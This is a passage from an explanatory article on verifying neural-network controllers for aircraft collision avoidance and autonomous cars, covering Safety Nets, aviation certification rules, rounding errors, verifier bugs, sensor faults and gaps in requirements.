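Both systems fit in the 512 MB of a current flight management computer and need far less than the one second available for each advisory. Christensen and colleagues report that the totals are smaller than the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X system requires, by almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. However, that ACAS X system covers a much wider range of situations than either.

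It is fairer to compare the Safety Net with a list of advisories. The Safety Net rounds every state to a grid point, so it needs only one advisory per point and none of the table's scores. At one byte per advisory, the list would take up about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. In both cases, it would be smaller than the Safety Net and would agree perfectly with the table without any network.

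Part of the reason is wasteful storage. Each VCAS exception takes about 280 bytes, although 17 would be enough, because the researchers chose a format that is easy to audit. They estimate that compact storage would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, less than the one-byte list.

The case for Safety Nets is stronger for larger tables. Covering the full range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points per network, so a list with one byte per point would need 1.2 GB for each network. If the networks made errors at the same rate as in HCAS, each would have about 4 million exceptions, or 21 MB at five bytes per exception. Forty such networks would need about 840 MB, which is too much for the flight computer. Nobody has yet measured the error rate at that scale, and Christensen and colleagues describe their results as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for the certified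 system.

The guarantee of agreement holds only at grid points. The HCAS grid has steps of 9 degrees for both angles, so an intruder 4 degrees to the left and one 4 degrees to the right both count as straight ahead. At 40,000 feet, those two positions are about 5,600 feet apart. The original table-based system interpolates between the scores of neighbouring grid points and might give the two positions different advisories. One advantage of rounding is that the controller gives a single advisory throughout each cell, which Bak and Tran's backward search relies on to analyse whole flights. Such an analysis would still be necessary, because a Safety Net copies any mistakes in the table.

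An earlier version, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021, also gives a guarantee between grid points. According to Christensen and colleagues, it divides the inputs into boxes bounded by the grid values. A verifier tries to prove that the network's advisories throughout each box are consistent with the table. If the proof fails, the system stores the table's entries for that box and uses them instead of the network. The researchers ran a fast bounding tool first, then used slower exact solvers, including Reluplex, on the boxes it left undecided.

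This stronger guarantee covered a much smaller problem, with a single value for the time until loss of vertical separation and one fixed speed for each aircraft. It still required checking 304,000 boxes. The two best designs agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and their stored boxes took up 162 kB and 39 kB. Christensen and colleagues give the size of the networks as 122 MB and 218 MB. The 122 MB figure seems too high for a network with 50 units per layer, because one such layer has only about 10 kB of weights. Their own guarantee does not cover the space between grid points, and they leave that extension to future work.

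### What aviation regulators ask for

Conventional aviation standards assume that engineers write requirements first and then develop software that meets them, documenting each stage. Training a network is more iterative, and the result depends on data. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that learned components can meet these standards up to assurance level C in selected applications, such as reading runway signs. The levels run from E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety, to A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Collision avoidance needs a higher level than C because a wrong advisory could be catastrophic.

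The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in April 2024. The agency expects engineers to set numerical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than in training. They must also verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft's computer against the model's requirements. Checking the onboard version would catch a fault such as the 16-bit overflow. Engineers need evidence that the model behaves stably throughout its operational design domain, including at the edges. Statistical tests alone cannot meet these expectations, because no finite set of tests covers every input. The US Federal Aviation Administration published its own roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024.

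Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets the main EASA objectives by design. They reason that the comparison with the table covers every grid point, so performance is the same in training and in use. That argument works only if the regulator accepts the grid as a description of the operational design domain, since real aircraft are nearly always between grid points. The assessment is the researchers' own, not a regulator's decision.

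The rules are still changing. EASA released a Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, which extends its guidance from machine learning to AI in general and splits the objective on new inputs into two parts, a limit derived from theory before testing and a limit confirmed on the trained model. Christensen and colleagues claim only the second for Safety Nets, because theoretical limits are too loose to be useful for large networks. The consultation on Issue 03 was still open when they wrote, so they used Issue 02 as their reference. They also described AS6983 as forthcoming. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is preparing this standard for learned components, which is known in Europe as ED-324.

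## What a passed check does not cover

A verifier proves that a mathematical function has a certain property for a set of inputs. This establishes that a machine is safe only if the proof is correct and the machine's computer calculates that same function. The plant and sensors must also behave as the engineers assumed, the inputs must stay within the checked limits, and the property must rule out any accident that would otherwise happen.

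### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a controller's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the controller rounds the result of every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. A computer that calculates $16{,}777{,}216 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216$ from left to right therefore gets 0, but it gets 1 if it does the subtraction first. The order of additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once, so the same network file can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

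These differences matter when a property holds only narrowly. Suppose a verifier proves that a turn scores better than "clear of conflict" by at least $m$ for every input in the box, and rounding changes each score by at most $\epsilon$. The turn is certain to win on the real computer only if

$$m > 2\epsilon$$

If the verifier proves only that the turn wins, $m$ could be as small as a billionth. For a sum of 50 products whose absolute values add up to 10, the standard bound on the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.00003. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but later layers can magnify them.

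*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example without any large numbers. The function $x/(|x|+1)$, which some networks use as their activation function, never decreases as $x$ grows in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. At $x = 15$ the result is 0.9375, but at $x \approx 15.0000029$ it is about 0.93749994. The error occurs when the program adds 1 to $x$. 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as they are just below it, so the sum rounds up to about 16.0000038 and the fraction comes out too small. If the function is required to be monotonic, a verifier that uses exact numbers would correctly prove that it is, but the program would still break that requirement.

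One remedy is to verify the program instead of the formula. General software verifiers can reason about rounding, so Manino and colleagues gave eight of them 912 short C programs, from single activation functions to whole networks, with known answers and a limit of 15 minutes of processor time each. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. The table shows the three tools with the most correct answers, and PeSCo:

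| Tool | Correct | False alarms | Missed violations | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |

Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified. PeSCo was the only one of the eight verifiers that declared unsafe programs safe. Whole networks were much harder to verify than single layers. CBMC was the only verifier to settle any of the 296 programs containing reinforcement-learning controllers, and it settled 80. Verifying networks this way is therefore not yet practical for a network the size of those in ACAS Xu.

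Network verifiers could also allow for rounding, but they would need to know how the deployed computer calculates. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier can bound the exact output correctly and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. They also built networks that deliberately change their behaviour with the precision or order of the additions, and each verifier they tested missed some of these changes. Ordinary networks aren't built this way, so the tests don't show how often rounding breaks a property by accident, but they do matter to a company that buys a network from a supplier it cannot fully trust. Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier can cover the deployed network if the computer always adds in the same order and the verifier exactly matches that order and the computer's precision and rounding rule, but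 they do not offer such a verifier.

For a controller, the plant also affects how much error is tolerable. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, describe a robot at distance $p$ from an obstacle that sets its speed $v$ once every $T$ seconds. It can only stop or move forward, and its control envelope allows any speed with

$$p - Tv \ge 0, \qquad v \ge 0$$

With exact numbers, the robot never hits the obstacle. But suppose the real speed can exceed the chosen one by 1 mm/s. Even if the controller always chooses zero, a robot that starts 1 m away can creep forward and reach the obstacle after 1,000 seconds. Stopping earlier only delays the collision. The robot has to be able to reverse, and the rule has to allow for the largest error $\delta$:

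$$p - T(v + \delta) \ge 0$$

At the obstacle itself, the robot must then choose to back away at speed $\delta$ or more.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert turn this idea into a method. They first check that some safe action exists whatever the errors are, then prove that the network stays safe under every error up to $\delta$. Finally, they use a tool called Daisy to generate fixed-point code, which stores numbers as integers with a set number of binary places. Daisy chooses enough places to keep the total error below $\delta$. They applied the method to cruise control and to VerticalCAS. One of the cruise-control envelopes from the earlier VerSAILLE work had the same weakness as the robot's, and they had to change it. This is the most complete of the remedies for rounding, because the code has to meet the same error limit that the proof allows.

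### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their answers are wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong results, together with violations reported without a valid counterexample, for eight of the 13 tools in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026:

| Tool | Wrong results or missing counterexamples | Instances settled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
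| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

Agate's developer attributes part of the tool's poor result to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The totals do not separate invalid counterexamples from false proofs, which are far more dangerous because they could put a faulty controller into service. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but running the network on it exposes the mistake.

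False proofs are also harder to detect, because the organisers usually learn of one only when another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports a property as proved if the values it found stay within the limit. Its developer calls these results unsound because the search may have missed the true extreme. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and counted only two errors of any kind. Its answers may mostly be right, but a low error count is not evidence that a tool's proofs are valid.

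Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a small tolerance. For example, if a network returns the distance of $x$ from zero, its output never exceeds 1 for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. The input 1.00005 is just outside that range and gives an output of 1.00005. If the tolerance covers the excess in the input, the judges would have to accept both this counterexample and another tool's correct proof that the output never exceeds 1.

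In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet its limits exactly, and they calculated the output themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted against any tool that had reported a proof. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earned its points, but the result did not count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers' output is also rounded, so a borderline case might come out differently on another computer.

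Benchmarks with known answers test the verifiers more directly. SoundnessBench contains 60 problems, some with counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual gradient searches. A tool that reports a proof for a problem with a hidden counterexample must be wrong, even if no other tool finds the counterexample. The networks built from 3-SAT puzzles serve the same purpose, as 50 of the puzzles have a solution and 50 do not. The competition organisers plan to consider scoring tools against such answers in future. ACT uses a test that needs less computation. During a run, it feeds sample inputs through the network and checks that every value lies within its calculated bounds. A value outside them reveals a bug, but passing does not prove that the bounds are right.

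A stronger remedy is to make the verifier supply a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the small network with units $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a certificate that the output never exceeds 1.5 could consist of three lines:

$$y_1 \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad y_2 \le \frac{1-x}{2}, \qquad y_1 + y_2 > 1.5$$

The checker confirms that the first two lines hold for every $x$ from $-1$ to 1. Adding them gives $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$, which contradicts the third line, so no counterexample exists. If the verifier split the problem, the certificate needs a contradiction for each branch, and the checker must also confirm that the branches cover every case. This proof does not depend on how the verifier found the certificate or how many bugs the verifier has.

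Such certificates can be very large. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network to prove property 1 of ACAS Xu, so a certificate based on that search would need a similar number of contradictions. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring checkable proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, engineers can run two verifiers that share as little code as possible, though both may still rely on the same mistaken assumption about rounding.

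### The plant and its sensors

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) put verified controllers on a real one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drives at up to about 2.4 m/s through a hallway with right-angled turns. A laser scanner measures the distance to the walls along 1,081 rays, and a neural network uses 21 of them to choose the steering angle. The researchers trained 12 networks with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. For ten of them, the tool Verisig proved that the car stays more than 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting position within a 20 cm range.

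Ivanov and colleagues then drove each controller ten times in a hallway with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the same hallway as it normally was. The table gives the share of runs in which the car did not hit a wall:

| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Normal hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, trained with TD3 (6) | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Verified, trained with DDPG (4) | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
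| Not verified, trained with DDPG (2) | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs in the hallway with covered surfaces and in 64 of 100 in the normal hallway, where one of them crashed in all ten of its runs. Ivanov and colleagues report that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the surfaces are covered. But the two controllers that Verisig could not verify did just as well with the surfaces covered, so these runs do not show that verification predicted which controllers would be safe.

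The crashes came from the sensor. When a laser beam hits a shiny surface at an angle, it may never return, and the scanner reports no obstacle in that direction. The proof used a model in which every ray returns. For rays that did return, more than 90% were within 5 cm of the model's prediction. The researchers added the fault to their simulation by deleting five rays at random near the turn. Four verified controllers were then safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the normal hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten runs.

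Engineers who know about a fault like this can include it in the model and repeat the proof. But a controller that was never trained for the fault will probably fail the new check, and Ivanov and colleagues could not train one that tolerated missing rays.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, offer a more general way to include sensor errors. They assume that the controller receives $\hat x = x + e$, where $x$ is the true state and $e$ is an error within stated limits. Their method treats the error as an opponent that picks the worst value at every moment. For each starting state, it calculates

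$$V(x) = \min_{e,\,d}\ \min_{t}\ l(x_t)$$

where $l$ is the distance from failure, negative or zero after a failure, and $d$ is any other disturbance. The controller is safe from every state with $V(x) > 0$. If the controller is a neural network, a verifier first bounds the actions it could choose for all possible errors, and the calculation then assumes the worst of those actions.

Such errors quickly use up the car's margin in the barrier example. At a measured gap of 50 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop closing, so it has 10 m to spare. If the true gap could be 3 m smaller and the true closing speed 1 m/s higher, the car may need 44.1 m and have only 47 m, which leaves 2.9 m. If the speed could instead be 2 m/s higher, it may need 48.4 m, which is more than the 47 m it may have.

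The result holds only for errors within the limits on $e$. Lin and colleagues point out that engineers can always make these limits large enough to contain every error the system will meet, but this makes the result more pessimistic. For the racing car, it would be far more pessimistic. A missing ray reads as 5 m even if the wall is 1 m away, and hardly any controller could stay safe if every distance might be wrong by 4 m. A model that allows only a few missing rays at a time would be more useful, but engineers would need evidence that more rays never go missing at once.

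Errors can also enter when engineers train a controller in one model of the world and verify it in another. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved a control envelope safe for a car on a single-lane highway, then trained networks in a widely used simulator. Their first network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs, but it crashed in 99.6% of runs when the car in front made an emergency stop. The simulator's other cars follow a model originally designed to study traffic jams and hardly ever brake hard, so the network had not learned to leave enough room.

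The verifier found the fault without any change to the simulator, because the envelope already allowed for the car in front braking as hard as possible. It listed 14,917 regions of counterexamples in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes, even with ordinary traffic. Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network with frequent emergency stops. This network had no crashes in 1,000 random tests, but the verifier still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples.

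Some of the resulting crashes seemed to contradict the proof of the envelope. In 221 cases, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could from the start, although the proof guarantees that this is safe. The simulator had caused these crashes by moving the cars in short time steps. If a program moves a braking car at its old speed for the whole of each step of length $\delta$, it overstates the stopping distance by about

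$$\frac{v\,\delta}{2}$$

At 30 m/s and ten steps per second, the error in the simulated car's position is 1.5 m. The error for the car in front is smaller if that car is slower, so the simulated gap can close when the real one would not. In Prebet and colleagues' example, the crash disappeared at 100 steps per second, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

Prebet and colleagues also found that "brake" meant different things in the specification and the simulator. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car, but under the simulator's default settings it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the target is 20 m/s, braking lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to that car. They changed the settings and trained new networks, because the written specification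 supported their reading. They note that engineers will not always have such a document to determine which of two models is right.

Their remedy is to check the assumptions while the car drives. With a shield based on the envelope, the first network had no crashes in either kind of traffic. A separate monitor can test whether the car moves as the equations predict, which would reveal worn brakes or an icy road. The shield they used acts only when this test passes, but in early experiments the simulator differed so much from the equations that the test would have failed in most situations. The researchers therefore reduced the test to checking that the car was still in the region the proof covers. A monitor of this kind can detect that a proof no longer applies, but engineers still need a safe response, which may be hard to find once the brakes have failed.

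### Inputs outside the box

A proof over a bounded set of inputs does not restrict what the controller does outside those bounds. For ACAS Xu, checking that an input is within the bounds takes at most ten comparisons, two for each of the five continuous inputs. The check doesn't need to measure how closely the input resembles the training data, because a property proved for the whole set holds even for combinations of distance, angle and speed that are missing from that data.

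Deciding what to do when the check fails is harder. The networks were trained on ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, so a drone flying at 60 is outside that range. Software could raise the value to 100 before passing it to the network, but the proof would then apply to an aircraft faster than the real one. A fallback needs its own safety argument, and a slower rule-based system or a restriction on flying at that speed may be a better choice.

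A range check can also switch off protection that is still needed. The simulator that Prebet and colleagues used occasionally produced speeds slightly outside the permitted range. Their shield acts only inside the region the proof covers, so these small numerical errors would have disabled it, and the team had to widen the limits on speed to keep it active. When an input leaves the permitted range, switching to a tested fallback is safer than letting the network continue unsupervised.

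A range check also cannot detect a wrong input whose value is permitted. In the racing car, a lost laser beam produced a reading of 5 m, the same reading the scanner gives in an open hallway. Comparing each scan with the previous one could catch only some of these errors. The scanner runs ten times a second and the car moves at most 0.24 m between scans, so the distance to a wall directly ahead cannot jump from 1 m to 5 m. But the reading from a ray that passes the corner of a turn can jump that far, and deleting rays near the turn was enough to reproduce the crashes. A second sensor that does not depend on reflected light would be a better check.

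For images, even membership of the proved set is hard to test. Every possible image passes a check that its pixels lie between black and white, including random noise. A box around one reference image is a stricter test, but new photographs almost never fall inside it. Suppose each input has a 99% chance of staying within $\delta$ of its reference value, independently of the others. With five inputs, all of them do so 95% of the time. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, the probability is

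$$0.99^{3072} \approx 4 \times 10^{-14}$$

Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the difference, but a change in lighting or position moves many of them at once.

Engineers can train a detector to recognise unfamiliar images, but the safety argument must then account for the detector's mistakes. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per image, a detector on a camera that takes ten images a second would raise a false alarm about once every ten seconds. Raising its threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through. Engineers also have to estimate its error rate from examples, and they cannot collect examples of conditions that nobody has thought of.

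If the proof used an image generator, a monitor could search for settings that closely reproduce the current camera image and raise an alarm if it finds none. If it finds a match, the proof covered that image, but perhaps for a different position. For example, a reflection might make an aircraft on the left of the runway produce an image that the generator produces for an aircraft on the right. The proof would cover the network's output for that image, but not the effect of that output on an aircraft on the left. A direct measurement of position would catch this error.

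### Requirements nobody wrote

A verifier checks only the properties it is given. The highway proofs rule out a collision with one other car, and the network check covers the case in which the other car is in front. Braking is always allowed in that case, however hard or frequent, so a controller that stopped for no reason in the middle of the highway would pass, even if the driver behind had no chance to react. When Prebet and colleagues included more cars, they assumed that each car was faster than the one behind it, which excludes traffic that slows down from the front.

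Sceptics argue that this limits the whole method. Engineers can write down only the dangers they have foreseen, while serious accidents often involve a combination that nobody considered. The properties that are easiest to express, such as limits on a score, may also be the least important. No one has a formula for "do nothing dangerous" that would cover a robot handling objects in a home. A certificate could make matters worse if managers take "verified" to mean "safe" and reduce testing. They conclude that verification shifts the risk from errors in the network to omissions in the requirements, which are harder to spot.

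Defenders of proofs reply that even a narrow proof rules out a class of failure completely, which testing cannot do. Automated tests, like proofs, miss whatever they were not set up to check, so a simulator that records only collisions will not report needless braking. Other experts can also check a written list of properties for omissions, but nobody can find them by reading a network's 13,000 weights. Engineers who have proved one class of failure impossible can focus their tests on the others.

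The reply is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the total risk the proof removes. If a type of failure causes one accident in a hundred, ruling it out leaves the other 99. Engineers have to estimate that share from accident records, tests and knowledge of the system. People who watch a machine operate can also notice problems that break no written rule, so proofs cannot replace trials on the real system.

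A requirement about outcomes, such as "the aircraft never collide", covers every cause of a collision that the plant model can represent, including causes nobody suspected, whereas a rule such as "turn if the intruder is directly ahead" covers only the one mistake its author had in mind. Bak and Tran checked an outcome requirement and found the ownship turning back into the path of an aircraft it had already cleared, which none of the ten ACAS Xu properties describes. Outcome requirements therefore answer part of the sceptics' objection, but they depend more heavily on the equations for the plant and the sensors. They also cannot reveal a harm missing from both the equations and the list of requirements, such as an avoidance turn that takes the aircraft into a third aircraft's path.
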